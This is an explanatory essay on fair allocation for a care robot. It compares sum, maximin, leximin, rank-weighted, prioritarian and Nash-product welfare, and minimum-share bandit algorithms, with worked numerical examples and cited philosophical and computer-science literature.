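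For two people, we can prove that (45, 45) is better than (180, 0) by comparing both with an outcome in between, such as (44, 43). The equity condition ranks (44, 43) above (180, 0), because the worse-off person has gained and is still behind. (45, 45) is a Pareto improvement on (44, 43), so it is also better than (180, 0). The same method works whenever one outcome has the higher minimum. If the minimums are equal, the Pareto condition ranks the outcomes by the other person's utility.

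Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that a verdict on conflicts between two people extends to larger groups under similar assumptions, which makes the condition more demanding than it first appears. If one person is at 1 and three others are at 100, the condition approves lowering one of the three to 3 in order to raise the first person to 1.3. It then approves doing the same to the other two, raising the first person by 0.3 each time, until the four are at 1.9, 3, 3 and 3. Three people have lost 97 units each so that one could gain 0.9, and the argument works for any number of losers. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves called the condition extremist.

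They also derived leximin without assuming it. They assumed that we can tell who is better off but can't compare the sizes of people's gains, and that people who are indifferent to a choice shouldn't affect it. Together with the other conditions, this means that either the worse-off person wins every two-person conflict or the better-off person does, and few would defend always favoring the better-off. But anyone who accepts the figures of 3 and 1 for Ana and Ben has already compared the sizes of their gains, so this argument doesn't commit them to leximin.

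### A person who is very hard to help

Suppose Ben gains only a hundredth of a unit per minute. To equalize the benefits, the robot must spend all but 12 seconds of the hour with him, and each person ends up with about 0.6 units, whereas Ana would have gained 180 if the robot had spent the whole hour with her.

Harsanyi made this objection with three examples. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would require giving the drug to the second patient, which he considered plainly wrong.

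The example is weaker than it looks, because the principle compares outcomes and the healthy patient may also die now if untreated. The lowest utility is then the same whichever patient the doctor treats, unless the cancer patient's life has already been worse. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of the healthy patient, who gains more.

The other examples avoid this problem. In one, a surplus can pay for either advanced mathematics lessons for a gifted person who badly wants them, or training that would bring only trivial improvements to someone with a severe intellectual disability. The second person is worse off either way, so the difference principle requires the training. In the other, a very expensive treatment would slightly help one person with such a disability, but only if others lose their higher education. The principle requires the treatment no matter how many people lose out.

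Rawls replied that maximin was not meant for small-scale cases like these. Harsanyi answered that the cases are easy to enlarge, since a country must also decide whether scarce medical staff should treat the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

A Rawlsian can answer the second point, because the limit concerns the kind of thing the principle governs rather than the number of people. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points to Rawls's claim that the right principle for regulating a thing depends on its nature. This doesn't answer the medical example, since a national health system plausibly belongs to the basic structure of society. And for a robot on a ward, a Rawlsian who gives this reply only concedes that Rawls gave no reason to use maximin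 there.

Leximin itself limits the problem when benefits have a ceiling. Cem, for example, needs only 20 minutes. Leximin also spends no time on someone the robot can't help at all, because it leaves that person at 0 and gives the time to the others. (Maximin ranks every plan equally in that case, since the minimum is always 0.) But this makes the difficult case stranger, because leximin gives Ben nearly the whole hour if he gains a hundredth of a unit per minute and none of it if he gains nothing, though the two situations hardly differ for him.

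### Graded priority

It is possible to favor the worse-off person without ignoring the size of other people's losses. Rank-weighted welfare does this with fixed weights. For two people, let *w* be the weight on the lower utility and 1 − *w* the weight on the higher:

W = *w* × (lower utility) + (1 − *w*) × (higher utility)

While Ana is ahead, moving a minute from her to Ben adds *w* to the score and subtracts 3(1 − *w*). These amounts are equal at *w* = ¾, the weight at which Buchak's cautious observer was undecided. If *w* is higher, the robot equalizes the benefits, and if it is lower, the robot gives Ana the whole hour. The weights of 2 and 1 from the earlier example are equivalent to ⅔ and ⅓, and since ⅔ is below ¾, Ben gets no time.

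Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, uses the standard Gini weights, which are proportional to the odd numbers. For two people these are ¾ and ¼, so this widely used version of the rule produces a tie in this example.

With Cem in the group, the standard weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, and the best plans range from (60, 20, 20) to (30, 30, 20). Ben is now guaranteed at least 20 units, although nothing about him or Ana has changed. This happens because a person's weight depends on their rank, which depends on how everyone else is doing.

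Prioritarianism makes the weight depend on a person's own level instead. The philosopher Derek Parfit formulated it to favor the worse off without treating inequality as bad in itself. The power means with p below 1 rank outcomes this way. At p = −1, for instance, the ranking is the same as adding up −1/*u* for each person. The best split then satisfies

1 / (3*a*²) = 1 / *b*², so *b* = √3 × *a*

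Ana gets about 22 minutes and Ben about 38, for utilities of about 66 and 38. Unlike the rank weights, this rule produces a compromise. For any p below 1, the ratio of Ana's time to Ben's is 3 raised to the power p/(1 − p). At p = ½, she gets 45 minutes and he gets 15. So even prioritarians disagree about whether the person who gains less per minute should get more time or less.

These rules also give very different results when Ben is hard to help. If he gains a hundredth of a unit per minute, rank weights give all the time to Ana unless *w* exceeds 300/301. With p = ½, Ben gets about 12 seconds. With p = −1, he still gets almost 57 minutes, though he gains less than 0.6 units from them. Graded priority therefore doesn't automatically avoid Harsanyi's objection. At p = −1, the weight on a further gain grows without limit as a person's utility approaches 0, so someone who stays near 0 can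 still take most of the robot's time.

### Buchak's argument from caution

Buchak argues for rank weights from how we take risks for other people. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but if you don't know his attitude to risk, Buchak thinks you should choose ice. Her general rule is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless you know that the person would accept more.

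People behind the veil choose for everyone, so they should be equally cautious. If they also have an equal chance of occupying each place, their preferences yield a rank-weighted rule. Buchak calls this view *relative prioritarianism*. It does not go as far as maximin because reasonable caution has a limit. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but gives the worst case too much importance.

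This seems a better model for a robot than Rawls's, since a robot also acts for people whose attitudes to risk it may not know. But Buchak doesn't say exactly how cautious the most cautious reasonable person is, and a small difference around ¾ determines whether Ben gets 45 minutes or nothing. A judgment about reasonable caution is unlikely to be that precise.

Weithman objects to the assumption of equal chances. To use it, people choosing principles for a society would have to know how many people would end up in each social class under each principle. That depends on wages, tastes and technology, which vary between societies. Buchak has replied that this knowledge wouldn't bias anyone, so the veil needn't hide it. Weithman answers that the choice of a society's most basic principles must meet moral ideals more demanding than impartiality, and that under those ideals the choosers may not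 use the information. He allows that Buchak's rule may suit other distributive questions. Dividing a robot's hour seems to be one of them, because the robot only has to count the people it serves.

Nebel's objection is more troublesome for a robot, which rarely knows exactly how its plans will turn out. In his example, two states of the world are equally likely, and the plans give Cat and Dan these utilities:

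| Plan | First state (Cat, Dan) | Second state (Cat, Dan) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 |

With weights of ¾ and ¼, plan C scores 32 in both states, while plan D scores 29 in the first and 39 in the second. If the robot applies the same caution to the two states, it gives the worse score a weight of ¾, so plan D scores 31.5 overall and the robot chooses C. But both people should prefer D. Cat does at least as well under D in each state, and Dan has an even chance of 28 or 32 under D, compared with 24 or 32 under C.

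The robot was cautious about a risk to the group's score that neither person faces. Averaging the scores would favor D here, but it would also rank a certain (3, 3) above a coin flip between (8, 0) and (0, 8), even though each person expects 4 units from the flip. Nebel concludes that such results undermine Buchak's argument, because people behind the veil would have no reason to choose a plan that is worse for everyone.

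### Leben and Keeling on self-driving cars

The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed maximin for individual decisions by machines, the kind of use that Rawls excluded. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) describes a car that can't avoid endangering someone. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each available action, then takes the action that self-interested people would agree to in a fair bargaining position. Following Rawls, Leben assumes that these people would use maximin.

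In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2018) asks how morality requires us to allocate risks of harm when someone must bear them, and argues that we should reject Leben's answer.

Suppose a car has one passenger and five pedestrians are in its path. If it swerves, the passenger has a 20% chance of survival and the pedestrians are safe. If it continues, the passenger is safe and each pedestrian has a 21% chance of survival. Under maximin, the car continues, because the worst-off person then has a 21% chance of survival instead of 20%. On average, about four people die if it continues, compared with 0.8 if it swerves.

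Self-interested people would probably not agree to this. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have about an 87% chance of survival if the car swerves and 34% if it continues. To justify continuing, Leben needs Rawls's claim that people in the bargaining position would ignore those odds, even though they are easy to calculate here. Leximin selects the same action as maximin because there is no tie to break.

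*Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) extends the approach to home care machines. In home care, the person who loses out is more likely to miss a visit than to die, which weakens the case for guarding against the worst outcome however much the others lose.

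## Maximizing the product of benefits

Maximizing the sum gives Ana the whole hour, and maximin gives Ben three quarters of it. Under Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, the robot divides the hour equally. If it spends *a* minutes with Ana and the rest with Ben, the product is

3*a* × (60 − *a*)

The product of benefits is highest at *a* = 30, where Ana gains 90 units and Ben gains 30, giving 2,700. If both gain 45 units, the product is 2,025, and if Ana gets the whole hour, it is 0.

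With Cem in the group, each person gets 20 minutes, for utilities of 60, 20 and 20. The product is 24,000, compared with 18,000 for leximin's plan, which gives utilities of 30, 30 and 20. If Cem could use only 10 minutes, the robot would give him all 10 and divide the other 50 equally between Ana and Ben.

Ana's rate of 3 units per minute doesn't affect the split, because it multiplies the score of every split by the same amount. Ben would get half the hour even if he gained only a hundredth of a unit per minute. Maximin would then leave Ana only 12 seconds, so Harsanyi's objection about people who are very hard to help is weaker against the product than against maximin. It still applies, since the robot would spend 30 minutes giving Ben 0.3 units when Ana could have gained another 90.

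The rule doesn't always produce equal time. Suppose the robot needs 20 minutes to set up equipment in Ben's room before he gains anything. His utility is then *b* − 20, and maximizing the product gives him 40 minutes and Ana 20.

### Equal percentage gains

Moving a little time from Ana to Ben raises the product if his utility rises by a larger percentage than hers falls. If Ana has 40 minutes and Ben has 20, their utilities are 120 and 20. Moving one minute to Ben lowers Ana's utility by 3, or 2.5%, and raises his by 1, or 5%. At 30 minutes each, both percentages are about 3.3%, so moving more time would not raise the product.

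Maximizing the product of utilities is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, and adding a small amount *d* to a utility *u* raises its logarithm by about *d*/*u*. Going from 5 units to 10 therefore counts as much as going from 50 to 100, whereas in a plain sum of utilities the second change counts ten times as much.

Network engineers call the same idea *proportional fairness*. As *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) describes it, if we switch to any other division, the winners' percentage gains add up to no more than the losers' percentage losses. Switching from (90, 30) to (45, 45), for example, reduces Ana's benefit by 50% and raises Ben's by 50%. The percentages cancel out, but the product falls by a quarter, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

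Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied how computers sharing a network should adjust the rates at which they send data. Their algorithms generalize a simple scheme in which rates rise by fixed steps and fall by a fixed proportion. They showed that the rates settle around a proportionally fair optimum.

Maximizing the product can divide resources differently from maximizing the sum or the minimum. Suppose a network has two links that can each carry 1 unit of data. One user's data must cross both links, and each link also carries data for one other user. The sum is highest if the user with the long route gets nothing and the others get 1 each. Maximin gives everyone ½. The product is highest when the user with the long route gets ⅓ and the others get ⅔ each. That user gets less because each unit they send takes a unit of capacity from each of the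 others. A robot faces a similar choice if helping one resident delays two others.

### From bargaining to welfare

The product originally came from a theory of negotiation. The mathematician Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating and asked what agreement they should expect to reach if they are rational and equally skilled at bargaining. He gave each person a utility of 0 if they fail to cooperate, and assumed the following:

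- They won't settle on an outcome if another available outcome is better for both.
- If their situations are symmetric, they gain equally.
- If they would choose some agreement from a large set of options, they would still choose it from a smaller set that includes it.

Each person's unit of utility is also arbitrary, so the result can't depend on it. Nash proved that only maximizing the product of the two people's gains meets these conditions.

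The proof is short for Ana and Ben. If we measure Ana's benefit in units three times as large, she gains 1 per minute, as Ben does. Their situations are then symmetric, so they must gain equally in the new units. Only giving them 30 minutes each does that without wasting time. Nash needed the third condition for less regular sets of options.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. The trade that maximizes the product of their gains leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5, for a product of 60. In this trade, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, their gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher total but a product of only 56. Giving up the ball raises the product because it lowers Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter.

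In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash also derived a solution from a step-by-step model of negotiation. But in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that exactly one solution satisfies a different set of four plausible axioms, and it differs from Nash's. It gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. The two solutions agree if Ana and Ben can each use the full hour. If Ben could use only 20 minutes, Nash's solution would give him all 20, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would give him 15.

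In 1979, the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned the product into a welfare function for a whole society. They measured utilities from a state that would be among the worst imaginable for everyone, rather than from the outcome of a failed negotiation. Nash's result concerns what two self-interested people would agree to, whereas their function ranks outcomes for someone choosing on behalf of others, as a robot's designer does.

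### Help that comes in whole units

Some goods a robot delivers, such as meal trays, can't be divided the way its time can. An allocation is *envy-free* if each person values their own bundle at least as much as anyone else's. This may be impossible when goods are indivisible, for example when there is only one item and two people want it.

Caragiannis and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one good*, or EF1. One person may envy another, but the envy must disappear if we remove some single item from the other person's bundle. In one of their examples, here with the values multiplied by ten, two people value three items as follows:

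| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Finn | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A robot that maximizes the sum of utilities gives Eva the first two items and Finn the third, for utilities of 10 and 2. Finn values Eva's bundle at 8 and would still value it at 4, twice his own utility, if she lost either item, so this allocation fails EF1. Moving the first item to Finn halves Eva's utility to 5 and triples his to 6. This raises the product from 20 to 30, its maximum, and neither person envies the other.

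Maximin can also fail EF1. In another of their examples, again rescaled, it gives three people utilities of 30, 10 and 6. The person with 6 would get 12 from either of the two items held by the person with 10, so they would still envy that person if one item were removed. Maximizing the product gives utilities of 30, 5 and 18, which meets EF1, although the lowest utility falls from 6 to 5.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that an allocation with the highest product is always EF1 and Pareto optimal. If Finn would still envy Eva whichever single item she lost, then moving a suitable item from her to him would raise the product, so it could not have been at its maximum. Letting people take turns choosing is an easy way to achieve EF1 alone, but it can miss trades that would benefit everyone.

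The theorem assumes that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. If extra items are worth less to people who already have many, only a weaker version of the theorem holds. Pareto optimality and EF1 also don't guarantee a sensible result. Suppose Eva values two items equally and Finn wants only one of them. Giving both to Eva is Pareto optimal and satisfies EF1, since Finn's envy ends once we remove the item he wants. Maximizing the product instead gives Finn that item and Eva the other.

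Spliddit, a nonprofit website for dividing goods, began maximizing the product of benefits in 2016. Earlier that year, a user had asked why its previous algorithm divided five equally valued items among three people as 3, 1 and 1. That division has the same sum and the same minimum as 2, 2 and 1, but its product is 3 rather than 4. Finding the highest product is computationally hard in general, but the method Caragiannis and colleagues developed for the site handled 50 people and 150 items in under 30 seconds, so the number of people on a hospital ward is unlikely to be an obstacle.

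### Four axioms for a robot that learns

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, ask which welfare function a learning system should use when it serves several stakeholders. In their model, a program takes a fixed number of steps per episode, and each step gives every person a reward between 0 and 1. A person's utility under a policy is their expected total reward per episode. The product therefore multiplies people's average totals, whereas Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-Learning scores each episode and then averages the scores.

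Mandal and Gan adapt four axioms from Kaneko and Nakamura:

- **Pareto optimality.** Every Pareto improvement must score higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality.** Only the ratios of people's utilities matter when we compare two policies. If switching from one policy to another multiplies everyone's utility by the same factors in two different situations, the policies must rank the same way in both.
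- **Anonymity.** This is another name for symmetry between people.
- **Continuity.** If a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must have the same score as it does.

They proved that if the program always has at least four available actions, every welfare function that satisfies the axioms ranks policies by the product of benefits. Maximin fails Pareto optimality, as Cem's case showed, and it also fails the ratio axiom. Rank-weighted welfare fails the ratio axiom whatever its weights, but it satisfies the other three axioms if the weights are positive and strictly decreasing.

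The theorem's proof covers only outcomes in which everyone has a positive utility, and ratios make no sense when someone has a utility of 0. Outside that range, the product fails Pareto optimality, as noted earlier.

### Should everyone accept the ratio axiom?

Only the ratio axiom rules out the sum, which satisfies the other three axioms. The table adapts Mandal and Gan's counterexample to maximin and lists Eva's utility first and Finn's second.

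| | Plan X | Plan Y | Higher sum | Higher minimum | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | Y | X | Y |
| Afternoon | (4, 16) | (6, 12) | X | Y | Y |

In both the morning and the afternoon, switching from X to Y raises Eva's utility by half and lowers Finn's by a quarter. The ratio axiom therefore requires the same choice both times, and in this example only the product selects the same plan both times.

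A defender of maximin can explain why the ranking should change. In the morning, Y makes Finn the worst-off person. In the afternoon, Finn is well ahead of Eva under either plan, so Y helps the person who has less. A defender of the sum can instead point out that Eva gains 2 units from Y each time, while Finn loses 1 unit in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. Both explanations rely on facts that the axiom excludes, so neither defender has a reason to accept the axiom if the numbers are comparable.

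The axiom's name, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", makes it look less controversial than it is, since it suggests Nash's condition that removing unchosen options shouldn't affect the choice. The sum and the minimum meet that condition, because each gives every plan a score that doesn't depend on what else is available. But they fail the further requirement about ratios.

The axiom is much more plausible if nobody knows what Finn's numbers mean. He might benefit four times as much in the afternoon, or he might have answered a questionnaire with a scale four times as long. If the robot can't tell which, a ranking that changes with the length of the scale is hard to defend. So the theorem gives a designer a good reason to use the product when utilities can't be compared between people, but it doesn't show that the product is fairer when they are comparable.

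### A guaranteed fraction

Mandal and Gan also show that if maximin can give each of *n* people something, maximizing the product gives everyone at least 1/*n* of what they would get under maximin. Ben, for example, gets 45 units under maximin and 30 under the product, well above the guaranteed 22.5.

No higher fraction would hold in every case. Suppose one plan gives Eva 10,000 units and Finn 1, and another gives them 100 each. Maximin always uses the second plan. Maximizing the product of their average utilities means using each plan half the time, which gives Eva 5,050 units and Finn 50.5 on average. Compared with maximin, Finn loses almost half his units and Eva gets about fifty times as many.

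Their proof establishes a stronger result than the theorem. If we divide each person's utility under any other policy by their utility under the policy that maximizes the product, the ratios add up to at most *n*. No single ratio can exceed *n*, so each person gets at least 1/*n* of the most that *any* policy could give them. Ana therefore gets at least 90 of her possible 180 units, and Ben at least 30 of his possible 60. Neither the sum nor maximin guarantees both of them half of their maximum, because the sum leaves Ben with nothing and maximin leaves Ana with a quarter of hers.

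The guarantee holds only if the robot can mix plans, and it applies to what each person gets on average. It also weakens as the group grows. Two people can each count on half of their best outcome, which is substantial, but in a care home with 20 residents each person can count on only 5%.

### The price while learning

A robot that doesn't know the effects of its actions will make mistakes while it learns. Mandal and Gan measure these by *regret*. For each episode, they subtract the score of the policy the program used from the score of the best policy, and they add up the differences. With *H* steps per episode, *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than the following, ignoring constants and logarithms:

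- Nash welfare: *n* × *H*ⁿ⁺¹ × *S* × √(*AT*)
- Maximin and rank-weighted welfare: *H*² × *S* × √(*AT*)

The regret bound for the product grows exponentially with the number of people, while the other bounds don't depend on that number. Mandal and Gan proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth when maximizing the product, since in some environments the regret is at least proportional to *n* × (*H*/2)ⁿ × √(*SAT*).

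The bound for the product grows exponentially with the number of people because the highest possible product does too. Each person's utility can be as high as *H*, so the product can be as high as *H*ⁿ, as Mandal and Gan note. Dividing each bound by the highest possible score leaves *n* × *H* × *S* × √(*AT*) for the product and *H* × *S* × √(*AT*) for the minimum, so the scaled bound for the product is larger by only a factor of *n*.

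The geometric mean has the same scale as an individual utility, so it is a better test. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) used it in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* to study a simpler problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among the same few actions. They found that with *N* people, the regret must grow as *T* to the power (*N* − 1)/*N* in the worst case, and they gave an algorithm that achieves this rate. Earlier algorithms for the product had achieved √*T* for any number of people.

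The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as *T* to the power −1/*N*. Halving it takes about 2ᴺ times as many rounds, or 4 times as many for two people and 1,024 times as many for ten. The number of rounds needed does grow exponentially with the number of people, though not because of the size of the product.

This happens because the geometric mean rises steeply near zero. If nine people have a utility of 1 and the tenth has 0, the geometric mean is 0. Raising the tenth person's utility to 0.001 lifts the mean to about 0.5. A small error in a program's estimate for someone who gains very little can therefore cause a large error in the score.

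Zhang and colleagues also showed that the program's regret can grow as √*T*, regardless of the number of people, if it learns after each round what everyone would have gained from every action. This holds even if the utilities change arbitrarily from round to round. A robot usually sees only the effects of what it did, but it could ask people what they would have preferred.

### Zeros, harms and fallback positions

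The most familiar objection to maximizing the product is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the robot can't help one resident at all, every plan scores 0, including plans that neglect everyone else. Caragiannis and colleagues avoid this with a two-stage rule. The planner first finds the largest group of people who can all benefit from the same plan, then maximizes the product within that group. If several groups tie for largest, their theorem holds whichever one the planner picks. But a robot that faces the same shortage every day and always breaks the tie the same way will leave out the same person each time.

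A zero can also help the product distinguish between options that have the same sum. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider how to train one AI system on feedback from groups who disagree. In their example, two groups rank three options in opposite orders, giving 1 to their favorite, ½ to the compromise and 0 to the option they like least. The sum is 1 for every option. The product is ¼ for the compromise and 0 for the others, so maximizing it selects the only option that gives both groups something.

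The product is harder to defend when someone's gain is barely above zero. It ranks (1, 1, 1) above (0, 1000, 1000), so two people lose 999 units each for a third to gain 1. The result is less extreme if the robot can choose between the plans at random. The product of expected utilities is then highest when the robot picks (1, 1, 1) about a third of the time, which gives the first person an expected 0.33 units or so and the others about 667 each. This follows the 1/*n* guarantee, but that guarantee covers only expected utility, so it doesn't help when the robot must make a single choice and people care about the actual outcome.

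With two residents, the product can also favor a plan that harms both, because two negative utilities multiply to a positive number. A robot might wake one resident and block the other's way, leaving them with utilities of −2 and −3. The product is 6, higher than the 5 for a plan that benefits them by 1 and 5. Nash avoids such cases because nobody would agree to a bargain that leaves them worse off than no bargain. A designer can likewise exclude any plan that makes someone worse off than they would be without the robot.

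That works only if some plan harms nobody. Otherwise the designer has to measure utilities from a lower starting point. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep the values positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant can change which policy scores highest.

The remaining objection concerns bargaining power. Suppose two residents each gain 1 unit per minute from the robot, but one of them could hire help worth 20 units if they failed to agree on how to share it. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback:

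(*x* − 20) × (60 − *x*)

The resident who can afford to hire help gets *x* = 40 minutes, and the other gets 20. This split may accurately predict how they would bargain, but it is a poor account of fairness, because one resident gets more of the robot's time because they have more resources.

The reply is that a welfare function doesn't need to copy a negotiation. The designer can measure each resident's benefit from a baseline of no help from the robot, regardless of what else the resident could arrange. Maximizing the product then gives each resident 30 minutes. Residents no longer get more time for having better alternatives, but one with a private nurse still gets as much of the robot's time as one who has no other help.

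## Minimum shares, merit and need

The sum, the minimum and the product all rank plans by people's utilities alone and treat people as interchangeable. They leave out facts that many people would consider relevant, such as that someone promised Ben half an hour, that Ana did most of the work, or that one of them pays for the robot. A robot can account for such facts by maximizing the total only within limits, or by dividing its time according to people's claims on it.

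### A guaranteed share of the hour

The simplest limit is a minimum share, a fraction v of the robot's time that everyone gets:

maximize u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, subject to each person receiving at least a fraction v of the time

With n people, v can't exceed 1/n. Ana gains 3 units per minute and Ben 1, so the robot gives Ben his minimum and Ana the rest:

| Minimum share | Ana's time | Ben's time | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
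|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 0 min | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 25% | 45 min | 15 min | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| 33⅓% | 40 min | 20 min | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| 50% | 30 min | 30 min | 90 | 30 | 120 |

A 50% minimum produces the same plan as Nash welfare, but only because Nash welfare also favors equal time in this example. If Ben's help requires 20 minutes of setup, Nash welfare gives him 40 minutes, while a 50% minimum still gives him 30.

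A minimum share protects both people, because Ben always gets some time and Ana never loses more than his guaranteed minutes, however hard he is to help. With a 25% minimum, she keeps 45 minutes even in the case where maximin would leave her only 12 seconds. Anyone can check that the robot has kept the guarantee by timing it, without knowing how much either person gains.

### Learning who does best with each turn

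A robot usually has to discover who gains or produces the most. Claure and colleagues treat this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each worker is one of the machines, and giving a worker the next part is like playing that machine once. The robot sees how well that worker did but not how well anyone else would have done. Their algorithm works as follows:

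1. Give everyone one turn.
2. Estimate each person's skill as their average result so far plus a bonus of 2√(ln T / m), where T is the total number of turns and m is the number that person has had. The bonus makes the estimate optimistic, especially for people the robot has rarely tried.
3. Divide the remaining turns into blocks of 1/v turns, and reserve one turn in each block for each person. With two people and a 25% minimum, each block has four turns, and the robot might reserve the first for Ana and the third for Ben.
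4. Give every unreserved turn to whoever has the highest estimate at that point.

Because of the bonus, the robot keeps trying someone after one bad result until it has enough evidence that they are worse.

This is the strict version, in which everyone's share after t turns is at least v − 1/t. In the random version, the robot picks the person with the highest estimate with probability 1 − Kv, where K is the number of people, and otherwise picks from the whole group at random. Everyone has at least probability v of getting each turn. When v is 25%, however, a person who always has the lower estimate has about a 6% chance of getting nothing in a given ten turns. Under the strict schedule above, that person never waits more than three turns.

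Claure and colleagues prove that the robot's regret grows no faster than about √(KT ln T), ignoring constants and smaller terms, so its average shortfall per turn shrinks toward zero. The comparison is with an ideal robot that knows from the start who is best but must respect the same minimum. The cost of the minimum itself therefore doesn't count as regret. For Ana and Ben, the standard at a 25% minimum would be 150 units rather than 180. At a 50% minimum every turn is reserved, so the robot has almost no regret, however much output the team loses. (What such minimums cost in practice is a separate question, which Claure and colleagues tested with pairs of Tetris players.)

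### Different kinds of task

Few people are worse than their colleagues at everything. *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Cuellar and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm in which the robot sees what kind of task comes next before it chooses a person. The minimum applies to each person's average share across all kinds of task, weighted by how often each kind occurs, so the robot can meet it by choosing people for the tasks where doing so lowers performance least.

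Guaranteeing each person a minimum share of the tasks doesn't always reduce output. If Ana is better at half the tasks and Ben at the other half, giving each task to the better person satisfies any minimum up to 50%. If Ben is better at only 10% of the work, any minimum above 10% reduces output.

One of their simulations had two equally common kinds of task. The weaker person's failure rate was 60 percentage points higher than the stronger person's on the first kind and 20 points higher on the second. If the weaker person must get at least 45% of the turns, a robot that ignores the kind of task would have 18 fewer successes per 100 turns than one that always uses the stronger person. Giving the weaker person only the second kind of task would reduce that loss to 9.

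Chen and colleagues also ran an online quiz about the United States and India with 37 pairs of participants, one from each country. With a minimum share of 33%, the pairs answered 56% of the questions correctly when the algorithm took the topic into account and 49% when it didn't. The algorithm also doesn't assume fixed skills, which is an advantage if people tire. In a simulation where the better person changed after every success, it succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 45% for a version of the optimistic algorithm.

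If shares are averaged across tasks, Ben may receive his whole share in tasks that hardly matter. For example, a ward robot could meet a patient's minimum by delivering newspapers and still make every urgent delivery to someone else.

### Shares of time and shares of benefit

A guaranteed share of the robot's time may be useless to the person who gets it. If Ben's task needs 20 minutes of setup, guaranteeing him 15 minutes gives him no benefit and takes 15 minutes from Ana.

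Recent algorithms guarantee benefits instead. Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, promise each person a fraction of the most the robot could do for them. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, set an absolute minimum, with examples such as a movie site that must bring each film provider a certain revenue. Applied to Ben, the guarantees compare as follows:

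| Ben's situation | 25% of the hour | 25% of the most he could gain | At least 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 unit per minute | 15 min, 15 units | 15 min, 15 units | 20 min, 20 units |
| The same, after 20 minutes of setup | 15 min, 0 units | 30 min, 10 units | 40 min, 20 units |
| Gains ¼ unit per minute | 15 min, 3.75 units | 15 min, 3.75 units | Impossible |

The absolute minimum can't be met in the last case because it would take 80 minutes. Guaranteeing each person a fraction of their best outcome is safer. Manupriya and colleagues prove that the robot can always meet these guarantees, on average, if the fractions add up to no more than 1, since it can spend each person's fraction of its rounds on whatever that person likes best.

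A robot can guarantee people minimum time more easily than minimum benefit, because it can count turns from the first day but has to learn how much people gain. Under the main algorithm of Manupriya and colleagues, the total shortfall from the promised minimums can grow as T to the power ¾ over T rounds. At that rate, halving the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. Ben Yahmed and colleagues offer two algorithms. One loses little output but allows shortfalls to grow as √T, and the other does the reverse.

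Guaranteeing someone a minimum total amount of help also doesn't ensure that the help comes regularly. *On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2025) combines minimum shares with a priority that grows the longer someone goes without a reward. The more weight its algorithm puts on output, the longer the weaker candidate waits between turns.

### Choosing the minimum

The rule doesn't explain why Ben should get 25% rather than 15%. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, raised this problem for the view that a society should maximize average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. People who hold this view can say only that the minimum they chose seems the most reasonable. Their choices might even match those the difference principle would produce, in which case it is unclear what their conception of justice is.

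The same ambiguity arises with Ana and Ben. A 25% minimum gives Ben 15 minutes, and so does the power mean with p = ½. To tell the two views apart, we have to change the example. If Ana gained 9 units per minute, the minimum would still give Ben 15 minutes, while the power mean would give him 6. A designer who thinks Ben should get less time in that case is weighing benefits and doesn't believe in a guaranteed minimum.

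The most promising way to set the minimum is by need. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* course notes describe an argument by Jeremy Waldron, who asked whether people behind the veil of ignorance would prefer Rawls's principles to utilitarianism with a guaranteed minimum, a combination philosophers call "restricted utility". In this argument, the minimum removes the fear of losing out that would favor Rawls's principles, and people have much to gain from a higher average above that level. Waldron bases the minimum on what people need. Otsuka also finds a well-motivated argument from reciprocity for restricted utility, but goes on to defend the difference principle.

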